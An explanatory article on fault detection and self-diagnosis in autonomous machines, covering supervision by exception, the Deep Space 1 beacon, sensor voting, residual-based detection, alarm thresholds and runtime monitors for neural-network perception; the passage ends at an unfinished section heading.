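# Fault Detection and Self-Diagnosis in Supervised Autonomous Systems

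## What it means to supervise machines by exception

Autonomous machines such as spacecraft, driverless cars and uncrewed aircraft do most of their work without a person at the controls, though a person usually remains answerable for them. Self-diagnosis, in which a machine detects its own faults and identifies the part responsible, matters most where one operator looks after many machines and cannot watch them all at once. The operator then supervises by exception (the older name is management by exception), letting the machines act on their own and stepping in only when a machine reports a problem or the operator notices one.

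Supervision by exception is one form of supervisory control. Cummings's *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (National Academies, 2018) distinguishes manual control, in which the operator acts on the task directly, from supervisory control, in which a computer mediates between the operator and the task. A pilot using a stick and rudder controls an aircraft manually, while one who types in a series of map positions and lets the autopilot steer is supervising.

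In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 study of air traffic control, Dekker and Woods trace supervision by exception to early writers on factory management, among them Frederick Taylor. Taylor advised in 1911 that a manager should see only condensed reports, in which an assistant had already marked every departure from past averages, good or bad. In the 1970s, engineers working on industrial control gave the assistant's job to a computer. Taylor's assistant reviewed reports that covered every element of the business, but a computer compares the readings it receives with preset limits, so trouble that doesn't show up in those readings never reaches the manager.

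### Monitoring, consent and exception

Forms of supervisory control differ in what the machine may do without a person's prior approval. Under continuous monitoring, the operator watches the displays throughout and corrects deviations as they appear. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. Under supervision by exception, the machine acts and carries on unless the operator stops it.

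Olson and Wuennenberg, in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, compare supervision by consent and by exception for an uncrewed aircraft that has to avoid a collision. Under consent, the aircraft computes an avoiding manoeuvre and asks permission to fly it. The designers must give the operator enough information and time to judge the proposal, which the authors cite research indicating is difficult when time is short. Under exception, the aircraft manoeuvres at once and the operator can countermand it afterwards. This removes the wait for approval, but they think it may demand more of the operator, who has to recognise what the aircraft is doing, understand why, and be able to stop it. An aircraft can also use different arrangements for different tasks. For example, it might report its position with no human involvement while the operator handles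 collision avoidance by hand, because the designers do not trust the alarms that warn of other aircraft.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level list of supervisory control, which Dekker and Woods reproduce, makes finer distinctions. At level five the machine acts only if the supervisor approves, which is supervision by consent. At level six the supervisor has a limited time to veto the action. At level seven the machine acts and must then inform the supervisor, at level eight it informs the supervisor only if asked, and at level nine it determines whether to inform anyone. The operator of a large fleet works close to level nine much of the time, regardless of what the manual specifies, because the machine's own checks determine whether a report goes out.

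Continuous monitoring, the alternative to supervising by exception, may be less safe than it looks, because a person can miss a good deal even when their whole job is to watch one machine. Olson and Wuennenberg describe studies of automated airliners in which pilots looked at particular displays just after entering an instruction, to confirm that the aircraft was doing what they expected. Pilots who missed a deviation then seem to have had trouble finding it later.

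### Faults, failures and the four cases

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a component, software or data that can cause a failure, in which the system no longer does what it is required to do. When a charged particle flips a bit in a spacecraft's memory, the craft has a fault. If the affected device resets and clears the error, the craft carries on without a failure.

Detection establishes that something is abnormal, isolation finds the faulty part, and recovery restores acceptable operation, for instance by switching to a spare. A machine can detect a fault without isolating it. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* describes escalating responses for spacecraft. For a very unlikely or very minor failure, designers may reasonably choose no response at all. The responses then escalate from sending down simple measurements, to raising an event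 that notifies the operators, to entering safe mode, a preset condition in which certain components are switched on or off. If a command from the ground does not bring the craft out of safe mode, the operators can send a new command sequence and, after that, new flight software. Safe mode needs only detection, and engineers on the ground may spend a long time afterwards isolating the fault.

At any moment a machine either has a fault or does not, and it either reports one or does not. That gives four cases.

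| | The machine reports a fault | The machine reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A fault is present | Fault reported: the operator can act | Fault unreported: nobody acts |
| No fault is present | False alarm: the operator spends time on a sound machine | Healthy and quiet: the operator rightly leaves it alone |

The operator can see whether a machine has reported a fault but has to infer whether it actually has one. When a machine has reported a fault, an investigation will usually settle the matter, though it takes time. Bajwa notes that the Kepler space telescope went into safe mode more than once because of sensor noise. When a machine has reported nothing, nothing prompts an investigation. A machine with an unreported fault looks the same to the operator as a healthy one until the fault does visible damage. If the fault leads to a failure and the operator still receives no warning, that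 is a silent failure.

Suppose an operator supervises 1,000 machines, 20 of which have a fault today. The machines' own checks detect 90 percent of faults (their detection coverage), and 1 percent of the healthy machines raise a false alarm. The operator then receives about 28 reports, 18 of them genuine. The other 972 machines are quiet, but two of those are faulty. Checking the 28 reports carefully won't find those two. To find them, someone has to inspect machines that seem fine, or the designers have to make healthy machines send a signal so that silence suggests a fault.

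### The Deep Space 1 beacon

NASA tried the latter on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. The *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Reports* from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California list the "beacon monitor" in a group of six technologies, any three of which the mission had to demonstrate. JPL engineers devised the beacon to save money. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor* that mission teams traditionally contacted a deep-space craft every day or several times a week, then spent many hours reading data that mostly showed normal operation. Each contact also took time on the large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network, which were in short supply.

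The beacon replaced most of that data with a tone. Onboard software compared readings from 76 channels, mostly temperatures and electrical measurements, with upper and lower limits. The limits changed with the craft's activity, so a reading could be normal during a manoeuvre but abnormal during a quiet cruise. The software selected one of four tones based on the result. The craft transmitted the tone at a scheduled time for about half an hour, because a continuous tone would have taken power from the ion engine. An antenna at Goldstone in California picked up the signal, a detector identified the tone, and the team received the result by email or pager. If the tone indicated that contact was needed, ground controllers arranged a full session and the craft sent a summary of events since the previous session.

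| Tone | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | All functions work as expected; no need to collect engineering data | |
| Interesting | A non-urgent event has occurred; make contact when convenient | A device reset to clear an error |
| Important | Make contact within a certain time, or the craft's condition may worsen or data may be lost | Memory nearly full |
| Urgent | A critical component has failed and the craft cannot recover by itself | Ion engine's gimbal stuck |
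| No tone | The beacon is not operating, the antenna is not pointing at Earth, or a fault has prevented transmission | |

NASA JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations*, a short page for the public, suggests that in practice one of the middle tones might mean contact within a month and the other contact within a week.

The last row of the table is the important one here. Because the ground expected a tone at a known hour, its absence was a reason for concern, though an ambiguous one. Sherwood and colleagues point out that a highly autonomous craft might have a task more important than confirming its health, and that a missing tone could then even be a good sign. But after some number of days without a tone, there is a problem. An operator therefore needs to know how long ago the last tone arrived and what the earlier ones were. The flight tests also revealed causes on the ground. *Beacon Monitor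 Operations Experiment*, JPL's report on the results by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, records a session in which strong wind repeatedly halted the antenna, and another in which the craft began transmitting before it had risen above the station's horizon.

The planners of SIRTF, an infrared space telescope, proposed a simpler design in which the craft would send a single tone only if it needed help. They planned to listen every two hours between full contacts, which were twelve hours apart, and so cut the longest wait for news of a problem from twelve hours to two. Sherwood and colleagues point out that without a "nominal" tone, when the ground heard nothing, it could not tell a healthy telescope from one with a fault that also kept it from transmitting. The full contacts would at least have limited how long such a fault could go unnoticed.

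Even a "nominal" tone shows only that the transmitter works and that the checks running at the time found no fault. If the checks miss a fault, the system still reports "nominal". Deep Space 1 came close to this. In March 1999 the team found that the flight software was storing sensor values from 128 to 255 as negative numbers, from −128 to −1. For a sensor whose normal range crossed that boundary, no workable pair of limits existed until the team started a corrected version in June.

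DeCoste and colleagues judged the experiment a success, and there is good evidence that the transmission worked. The ground detected all four tones when engineers commanded them directly. In three runs in April 1999, the onboard software supplied the tone, and a ground engineer who did not know which to expect identified it each time. It was the tone for "interesting" all three times. The software that would have sent the "urgent" tone after a serious fault was on the spacecraft, but the team never enabled it, and the mission did not rely on the beacon operationally during its primary phase. The tests therefore showed that a faint tone can cross deep space and reach a pager, but not that a real emergency would have triggered the right tone.

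An experimental version of the software, which learned its limits from past data and monitored ten temperature sensors, raised three alarms in the primary mission. Two were false alarms, which the team traced to the craft turning, as expected, to take navigation pictures. The team had not explained the third when it wrote its report. It estimated that the beacon would save 30 hours of antenna time every four weeks in the extended mission and cut the tracking bill from $29,198 to $10,950. This estimate assumed that the team would feel able to drop every other full contact.

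### The double bind

When a system reports trouble, the operator must still decide whether and when to step in. Dekker and Woods argue that supervision by exception makes this decision nearly impossible to get right. They were examining proposals from the 1990s, known in the United States as free flight, to let aircraft choose their own routes and keep their own distance from one another. Controllers would intervene only when the aircraft could not resolve a conflict themselves or the airspace became too crowded.

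They distinguish between anomalies and exceptions. An anomaly occurs when the process departs from what people expect, such as when an aircraft loses its radio. An exception is a judgement that whoever is dealing with the anomaly is not coping, or soon will not be. A computer can often detect an anomaly, but flagging an exception is much harder because it depends on what the flight crews are about to do.

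Free flight did not exist, so Dekker and Woods staged incidents that could happen under it. They recruited an airline dispatcher, a pilot and four working controllers, who averaged nearly 14 years' experience, and trained them on the proposed rules with mock pages from future handbooks. The six then gathered around a still picture of a radar screen showing two crossing streams of traffic and one aircraft that had just reported starting a climb when its radio and altitude reporting failed. They had no time limit, and the researchers filmed them as they discussed the problem and marked up the picture.

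One controller wanted to take every incoming aircraft under direct control, five miles apart. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would waste airspace. Someone proposed that all aircraft announce their moves first, but a colleague said the messages would overload a busy controller. Taking over only the nearest few would mix controlled and uncontrolled aircraft, which might make matters worse. A general warning would not help much, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. The group agreed on none of these proposals, and one controller finally asked whether they had to do anything at all.

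Dekker and Woods conclude from this and their other staged incidents that the controller faces what they call a double bind. Early on, the controller cannot tell which aircraft the problem will affect, so any intervention has to be broad, which is hard to justify on thin evidence. By the time the evidence is in, the situation is already going wrong, and the controller has to take detailed control of a few aircraft quickly. They argue that an automatic flag does not help, because somebody must choose its threshold. If the threshold is high, the controller takes over a deteriorating situation, and if it is low, the flag goes off before the warning means much and without using what the controller knows about the context.

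Training will probably make controllers only marginally better at judging when to intervene, and experience probably won't teach them the right moment either. A late intervention that ends in a near miss pushes controllers to act earlier. But when they intervene early, they can't tell whether they needed to, so they may drift back to waiting until another close call.

The study is thin evidence for a general law. Six people discussed a still picture, in incidents that the researchers had designed to expose weaknesses. Nobody gave the same incident to a group working under conventional control, who would quite possibly have had trouble with the lost aircraft too. Because the picture never moved, nobody in the study took over late, so the claim about late intervention rests on reasoning. It has some support from a 1976 report on newly automated steelworks, cited by Dekker and Woods, which described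 supervisors who were unsure how their own actions would interfere with the automatic corrections and frequently left anomalies to grow.

Much of the controller's difficulty in timing an intervention also comes from the airspace. Early intervention had to be broad because the aircraft were in one another's way, and late intervention was dangerous because aircraft cannot stop and wait. Deep Space 1 had no traffic around it, and when its software could not correct a fault, the spacecraft shut down its engine and went into standby. A long enough loss of thrust would have made it miss its asteroid, but it had a margin of a few weeks. Intervening late is therefore much less dangerous for an operator whose machines can halt safely than for an air traffic controller.

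Without supervision by exception, machines would often get less attention. DeCoste and colleagues argue this about the beacon. Budget cuts were already reducing the number of scheduled contacts, and if an ion engine stopped just after a weekly session, a week or more might pass before anyone knew. A tone between sessions could shorten that delay to a few days or less. Air traffic planners faced a similar pressure, because a controller can handle only a limited number of aircraft individually.

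Dekker and Woods want machines to show continuously how much effort it takes to keep things on target. An autopilot could, for instance, display that it needed more and more rudder to hold a heading. The supervisor could then ask questions and ease into the problem before the automation reached its limit, without going back to constant watching. The "interesting" and "important" tones on Deep Space 1 provided a little of this early warning, since they could reach the ground before an emergency. Each still depended on a reading crossing a limit, so a slow deterioration that crossed none would have been reported as "nominal".

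## Building a machine that can detect its own faults

To report a fault, a machine must first distinguish abnormal behaviour from normal by comparing its readings with a reference. The simplest checks compare a reading with a fixed limit. More elaborate checks compare it with a second sensor, a model's prediction, or the data that engineers used to train a component. These checks catch faults that a fixed limit misses, but they need more hardware or computation and can fail in more ways.

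### Range checks and watchdog timers

A range check compares a reading with an upper and a lower limit, as the software behind Deep Space 1's beacon did. Bajwa explains how engineers set up such checks on a spacecraft. They choose which quantities to monitor, such as tank pressure, temperature or voltage, limited to what the sensors can measure and the onboard computer can process. They give each quantity at least two sets of limits, yellow and red, based on experience or on the vendor's advice. They also set a persistence, the time a reading must stay beyond a limit before the software treats it as a fault. A longer persistence filters out brief noise but delays the alarm.

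Range checks take very little computation, since each is a single comparison, and they catch faults that push a reading far from normal, such as an overheating battery or a leaking tank. They miss any fault that leaves the reading within its limits. An airspeed sensor that freezes at a typical cruising speed will pass a range check for the rest of the flight.

A watchdog timer checks that the software is still running. The software must reset the timer at regular intervals, and if it doesn't, the timer restarts the computer or shuts the machine down. Mazouchi's *Fault Detection and Isolation* describes a watchdog timer and a graceful shutdown as the minimum fault handling in a working production system. The timer costs almost nothing and catches a program that has crashed or is stuck in a loop, but it misses one that computes wrong answers and still resets the timer on time. A restart also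 reveals little about its cause, which engineers must then find. Bajwa attributes several unexpected computer resets on the Mars rover Curiosity to a bug in the processor.

### Duplicated sensors and voting

A machine with two sensors for the same quantity can detect a fault even when both readings are within limits, because the readings will disagree. The disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so the machine usually has to stop or switch to a fallback. With three sensors, it can follow the two that agree, ignore the third and keep operating.

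Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of failing during a mission, and the failures are independent. A vote among three sensors goes wrong only if at least two of them fail, which has a probability of 3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³, or about 1 in 3,400. A single sensor is more than 30 times as likely to fail.

In practice, failures are often not independent. A common-cause fault disables several copies at once, for example when ice blocks every airspeed tube on an aircraft or when three computers run the same faulty code. If one in twenty sensor failures has a common cause, all three sensors fail together with a probability of 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. The vote is then wrong in about one in 1,300 missions, and adding more identical sensors cannot bring that rate below one in 2,000. If all the sensors fail in the same way, their readings still agree, so the vote cannot detect the fault.

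Spare sensors also add weight. *Diagnosis for Control and Decision Support in Complex Systems* (Blanke, Hansen and Blas, 2011) notes that large aircraft carry several heated pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, but that small drones usually lack the space and weight allowance for them. Even large aircraft have had pitot faults. Spacecraft designers face the same constraint. According to Bajwa, the Saturn probe Cassini carried two main engines, and four reaction wheels to control three axes of rotation. Its designers still accepted some single faults that could end or seriously degrade the mission, including a burst propellant tank and a short circuit in the cabling, because large design margins made them unlikely. LADEE, a much smaller lunar orbiter, had a tighter mass budget, so its engineers looked for different equipment already on board that could do a failed part's job.

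Blanke and colleagues recommend a compromise in which designers duplicate only a few essential components. For the rest, software detects a fault and switches to a degraded but acceptable way of working. This saves weight, but it requires the machine to detect a faulty sensor without an identical one to compare it with.

### Residuals from a model of the machine

A model can take the place of a second, identical sensor. It uses the machine's other measurements to predict what a sensor should read, and the difference between the prediction and the reading is the residual. Blanke and colleagues tried this on flight data from a small drone that had crashed after its pitot tube clogged. A pitot tube measures airspeed and sits in the airstream, where dust or freezing water can easily block it. The flight controls may then act on a wrong airspeed.

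The software first predicts the airspeed. It can subtract an estimate of the wind from the drone's velocity over the ground, which comes from the satellite navigation receiver (GPS), or calculate the airspeed from the propeller's rotation speed and the angle of the drone's nose. Blanke and colleagues found both predictions by listing all seven relations among the speeds and all five unknown quantities. Solving for the unknowns takes five of the relations, and the other two can serve as checks. No software can check a machine's sensors without such spare relations.

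Subtracting the pitot reading from each prediction gives two residuals:

R₁ = |GPS velocity − estimated wind| − pitot airspeed

R₂ = airspeed estimated from the propeller − pitot airspeed

In a healthy drone, both residuals stay near zero, apart from noise. The software normalises each residual by dividing it by its standard deviation in healthy operation, so that a value of 3 means the same for an airspeed as for a temperature. It compares the result with a threshold and may require the residual to stay beyond that threshold for several tests in a row before raising an alarm.

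The last step is to use the pattern of residuals to isolate the faulty part. The pitot reading appears in both equations, so a blocked tube disturbs both residuals, while faults elsewhere disturb only one.

| Faulty item | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Pitot tube | Disturbed | Disturbed |
| GPS receiver or wind estimate | Disturbed | Near zero |
| Propeller speed or nose angle | Near zero | Disturbed |

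The software can isolate a fault only if that fault produces a unique pattern of residuals. A bad GPS receiver and a bad wind estimate produce the same pattern here, so the residuals alone cannot separate them. Blanke and colleagues suggest that in some such cases the machine can deliberately change a control input and check how the residuals respond. The table also assumes that only one fault occurs at a time. A GPS fault and a propeller-sensor fault together would look like a blocked pitot tube.

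The method adds no weight, but engineers have to build a model that is accurate enough across the machine's full range of operating conditions. Where the model is wrong, a healthy machine has large residuals and raises false alarms.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the noise in a normalised residual follows a normal distribution and the software runs ten independent tests a second, or 36,000 an hour. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations in either direction, a healthy machine crosses the threshold on 0.27 percent of tests, which makes about 97 false alarms an hour. With a threshold of 5, there is about one false alarm in 48 hours. That may be tolerable for one machine, but a fleet of 1,000 machines with one such residual each would still produce about 21 false alarms an hour. (How many of all the alarms are true also depends on how common faults are.)

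The higher threshold causes the software to miss more real faults. If a fault shifts the residual by 4 standard deviations, the average reading is one standard deviation above a threshold of 3 and one below a threshold of 5. The software therefore detects the fault in 84 percent of samples with the lower threshold, but in only 16 percent with the higher one.

The software can do better by keeping the threshold at 3 and requiring three crossings in a row, because a lasting fault gives it many samples. The table gives the results for the same noise and fault.

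| Alarm rule | False alarms | Average time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3 | 97 an hour | 0.1 seconds |
| One reading beyond 5 | One in 48 hours | 0.6 seconds |
| Three readings in a row beyond 3 | One in about 1,400 hours | 0.4 seconds |

Persistence does better than the high threshold on both counts here, although it would miss a fault that shows up only as isolated spikes. The calculation depends heavily on the noise being independent. If each reading resembles the one before it, a single disturbance can push three readings in a row over the threshold, and false alarms become much more common than the table shows.

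Real noise may break both assumptions. In the drone's fault-free data, Blanke and colleagues found that successive residuals were correlated. When they filtered out the correlation, the remaining noise followed a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal one. If the middle half of each distribution covers the same range, about 8.5 percent of Cauchy readings fall more than 5 of the normal distribution's standard deviations from the center. A designer who assumed normal noise and expected one false alarm in 48 hours would get about 3,000 an hour.

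Blanke and colleagues therefore used a test designed for Cauchy noise. It compares how well two explanations fit a run of readings: that the residual is still centred on zero, or that its centre has shifted. They estimated from flight data that their threshold would give a false alarm in about 2 of every 100,000 tests. They also advise designers to check any threshold against real data, because the theoretical value can differ greatly from the one a machine needs.

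The detector, when run on the recorded data from the crash, raised an alarm about 14 seconds after the estimated start of the blockage. The drone crashed some 120 seconds later, which would have left time to act. This shows that the method can work with real noise and without an extra sensor, but a single crash is not enough to determine how often it would catch a blocked tube.

### Slow drift

A slow drift can go undetected under any of these thresholds if the model adapts to it. Engineers often let a model adapt because parts wear and conditions change, so a fixed model would eventually raise false alarms on a healthy machine.

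Suppose that at each of the ten tests a second, the model moves its prediction 1 percent of the way towards the sensor's reading. The sensor then begins to drift by 0.01 standard deviations a second. A fixed model's residual would pass 3 standard deviations in about five minutes, but the adapting model stays only 0.1 standard deviations behind the drift. After an hour the sensor is wrong by 36 standard deviations, yet the alarm rate has changed too little for an operator to notice. With a threshold of 3, the machine raises about 102 alarms an hour, compared with 97 when it is healthy. With a threshold of 5, it raises one in about 43 hours instead of one in 48.

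The drone could have a similar weakness. Its wind estimate depends partly on airspeed. If the software takes that airspeed from the pitot tube, a gradual blockage might look like a change in the wind. Designers can guard against this by keeping a fixed reference alongside the adapting model, or by limiting how much the model may change in total before someone inspects the machine.

Control systems can compensate for a fault in much the same way. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* (Khalastchi and Kalech, 2019) describes a drone with a stuck aileron, one of the surfaces that control its roll. The autopilot corrects for it and the drone keeps flying, but with more drag and higher fuel consumption. Checking only the flight path would miss the fault, while checking fuel use or the autopilot's corrections could detect it. This is one more reason to display control effort, as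 Dekker and Woods proposed.

### Monitors for learned components

These methods are difficult to apply to a component that has learned its task from examples, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image. Engineers have no equation for where the pedestrians should be, and the network may miss one without giving any sign of an error. Designers therefore add monitors that estimate when the network's output is unreliable.

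*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these monitors by what they check. One type checks whether the machine is operating in the conditions it was designed for, another checks whether the input resembles the training data, and a third looks for signs of error in the network's internal values or output. The researchers tried one of each type on a network that finds the runway in images of a landing. The first used the aircraft's position and angles to check that it was on a normal approach. The second measured four simple properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, and rejected extreme values. The third compared values from a late layer of the network with those recorded when the network had been right.

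The test used 2,212 synthetic images, and the network was wrong on about 20 percent of them. Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images it got wrong. They also rejected correctly handled images amounting to 31 percent of the test set. The shares in this table are calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Share of wrong results rejected | Share of correct results rejected |
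|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors did little better than rejecting images at random. Together, the monitors caught nearly as many errors as the sum of what each caught alone, so Dario and colleagues call them complementary. Monitors that rejected images at random would produce the same result, since each would reject a largely different set. Among the images that passed all three monitors, the network was still wrong on about 18 percent, hardly better than the 20 percent without monitoring. The researchers judge that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

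The researchers then corrupted the images with noise, blur, fog and excessive brightness. At a medium level of random noise, the network was wrong on 60 percent of images. The image-properties monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. That may be the right response to a damaged camera, although it leaves the aircraft without a runway detector. With a medium level of frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39 percent of images, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors.

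Fault detection is difficult partly because a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested how well monitors could identify the failures of a network that detects people in photographs. They scored each monitor by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, so 50 percent is no better than chance. On ordinary photographs, three monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs scored between 52 and 54 percent.

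The researchers' own monitor scored 93 percent. They trained it on examples of the network succeeding and failing, and gave it a second, general-purpose vision model called DINO. The monitor compares the two models' internal representations of an image and treats a large difference as a warning. With the threshold set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the network found 84.5 percent of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3 percent across all images.

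The monitor did less well on unfamiliar material such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, where its AUROC fell to 80 percent. In the accepted images from these sets, the network found on average only 34 percent of the people, up from 29 percent without the monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85 percent for both familiar and unfamiliar images in their conclusion, but their results do not support this. For weather alone, the share of people found rose from 66 to 71 percent. The monitor requires running a second large model on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues call this overhead significant but did not measure the delay, which matters a good deal in a moving vehicle.

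Training a monitor on failures doesn't guarantee a good result. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a monitor that needs much less computation. It checks a network that detects road users with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The monitor uses simple statistics of the network's internal values over four successive frames to predict whether the network has missed any road users in a corridor 50 metres ahead. The part that analyses the sequence takes less than a fifth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

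The monitor's AUROC was 70 percent, against 69 percent for a version that looked at one frame at a time. To catch 95 percent of the frames in which the network had missed something, the monitor also had to flag 76 percent of the frames in which the network had missed nothing. To catch half of the failures, it still had to flag 24 percent of the frames without one. It could not usefully call an operator by itself at either setting. The network's own confidence was worse than chance at identifying failures, with an AUROC of 44 percent. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss but also more objects that the network detects with high confidence.

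Other monitors look for contradictions in the network's output over time. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor tracked each object and raised an alarm if, for example, a nearby pedestrian disappeared from the output without having left the area. It caught 29 of 31 silent failures in 100 difficult scenarios. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent per scenario, which would mean many false alarms for a fleet that drives all day. A check for disappearances also cannot catch a pedestrian the network never detected.

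Engineers can also check perception the way they check duplicated sensors, by running different networks on the same scene and looking for disagreement. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines this comparison with a monitor for unfamiliar scenes. Its first evaluation was qualitative and tested each monitor separately, so it shows that the design can detect some disagreements but does not measure how often it would miss one or raise a false alarm.

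US regulators are now investigating a monitor of this general kind that is used on public roads. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, includes software that should detect when poor visibility is degrading the system's performance and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining whether the software fails to detect this and warn drivers appropriately. Its summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*, the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million when it began in October 2024. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that Tesla has updated the software, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. In a letter of 2 July, NHTSA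 (2026) asked Tesla for further information. An investigation is not a finding of a defect, and the nine crashes cannot be used to estimate how often the software warned drivers correctly.

### Checks that share the fault

The runway experiment also shows how a check can fail when it depends on the thing it is checking. On clean images, the monitor of the network's internal values was the most discriminating of the three monitors. With the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of images, and this monitor caught only about one error in seventeen. Dario and colleagues explain that because the monitor depends on the network, whatever disturbs the network tends to disturb the monitor too. They recommend first filtering out obviously abnormal images with a monitor that doesn't use the network.

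Two checks can share a weakness that is hard to see. Blanke and colleagues describe a tractor that follows rows of cut grass using GPS, motion sensors and a stereo camera. Its software locates the row from the three-dimensional shape of the grass and, separately, from its texture, then compares the results. This can catch errors in the stereo calculation, which sometimes makes objects appear or vanish. But both results come from the same camera, so dirt on a lens could spoil both. The software also compares them with the row's position on a GPS map, and that check doesn't have the same weakness.

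A system can also perceive its surroundings wrongly while its internal readings remain consistent. Suppose a driverless car's network misses a pedestrian and reports an empty road. The planner chooses a path straight ahead, and the motors and steering follow its commands. All the temperatures and voltages are within limits, the watchdog timer receives its resets, and the car's speed matches the model's prediction. More checks of this kind won't help, because none of them tests whether the road is empty. The car needs to compare the network's output with an independent source that could have detected the pedestrian, such as a different type of sensor.

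Shared weaknesses also make it hard to estimate what share of its faults a machine will detect. Suppose one check catches 80 percent of faults and another catches 70 percent. If they miss faults independently, together they catch 1 − (0.2 × 0.3), or 94 percent. If the weaker check catches only faults that the stronger one would have caught anyway, together they still catch only 80 percent. Designers who assume independence without testing it may expect to miss 6 percent of faults when the true figure is 20 percent.

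Engineers also have to calculate coverage from a list of faults, which can include only those they have thought of. About a month after Cassini's launch, controllers pressurised its propellant tanks for the first time and found that the main regulator leaked. Bajwa reports that the leak required a considerable redesign of the fault protection, including how it applied its thresholds. Coverage of 90 percent therefore means that the checks detect 90 percent of the listed faults, at a particular threshold and fault size. Checks that catch nearly every blocked pitot tube might miss almost all of those whose readings drift slowly.

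### Faults of coordination in robot teams

A team of robots can fail even when every robot in it is healthy. Khalastchi and Kalech give the example of robots that gather resources. A faulty plan sends two of them to the same area, where they get in each other's way, and leaves another idle. All three would pass their own checks, so only a person or program that compares the robots' activities with the team's task can detect the problem.

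The cause would still be uncertain, because the idle robot might have wrongly reported that it was busy, or the other two might have lost contact and been unable to divide the area between them. Khalastchi and Kalech distinguish faults in the plan from faults in coordination. In a coordination fault, the plan is sound but the robots fail to carry out their parts in the right order or at the right time. Such a fault can begin in a single robot, for instance with a wrong perception or an overloaded processor. To isolate it, the diagnostic software has to trace it from the team to the robot and then to the component.

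Robots in a team can also check one another. If each robot has the plan, it can roughly predict what the others should be doing and report any that behave unexpectedly. For example, when two robots head for the same resource, a third can alert them. This adds little hardware but requires communication and a shared plan, both of which can fail. Larger teams also have more dependencies. If the shared plan is faulty, the robots will predict the wrong behaviour and report nothing when it occurs.

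### What developers use

Most published work describes checks that developers could use, and there is much less evidence about which ones they do use. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked developers which checks they used while their systems were running. The most common was monitoring variables and their ranges (29 percent), followed by monitoring whether the system met its requirements (21 percent) and checking that an action had achieved its intended result (16 percent).

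The paper appeared in 2025, but the developers answered the survey between April and June 2019. Only 34 people answered this question, and they could choose several methods, so the percentages are probably shares of all answers rather than of developers. Forty percent of the survey's respondents worked in the space industry, more than in any other, and only 12 percent of the autonomous components they described used machine learning. The results suggest that simple range checks were common in 2019, but they are weak evidence of current practice in driverless cars. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to find out what has changed.

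They also asked what happened after a check found an error. The most common answer was notifying a human operator, at 30 percent, followed by handing control to the operator, at 20 percent. In 16 percent of answers, the system acted on its own.

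## Deciding when and how the machine calls the operator

Designers must decide in advance when a check that detects something abnormal should interrupt a person. An operator who supervises many machines has little time for each, so a false alarm takes attention from another machine that may need it. The number of false alarms depends on how good the checks are and how rarely the machines have real faults.

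### How many alarms are true

Suppose a machine is faulty in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The check detects 99 percent of faults and raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time when the machine is healthy. In 100,000 checks, the machine is faulty in 100, and 99 of those raise an alarm. It is healthy in the other 99,900, and 1 percent of those, or 999, raise a false alarm. The operator receives 1,098 alarms, of which 99, or about 9 percent, are true.

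In general, if p is the share of checks that meet a fault (the base rate), d the share of faults detected and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If the designers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent, about 100 false alarms remain alongside the 99 true ones, so about half of all alarms are true. If they instead raise detection from 99 to 100 percent, the operator gets one more true alarm and the share of true alarms stays at about 9 percent. When faults are rare, reducing false alarms makes alarms far more credible than catching the last few faults does. As a rough guide, half the alarms are true when the false-alarm rate equals the base rate of faults.

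Where faults are more common, a much larger share of the same check's reports can be genuine. In the fleet of 1,000 machines with 20 faults described earlier, faults were 20 times as common, so about two-thirds of the reports were genuine at the same false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Engineers who test an alarm by inserting many faults may therefore be surprised by how often it is wrong in service.

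Silence is much more reliable in this example. Of the 98,902 checks that raise no alarm, only one misses a fault. Even if the machine detected only half of all faults, only about one in 2,000 silent checks would miss one. The operator would then be right to trust almost any single silence, although half the faults would go unreported.

Designers can raise the share of true alarms by having the machine run a second check before it calls the operator. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, it confirms 98 of the 99 true alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones. About 91 percent of the alarms that reach the operator are then true. If the two checks share a weakness, the second removes far fewer false alarms.

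### Weighing a missed fault against an interruption

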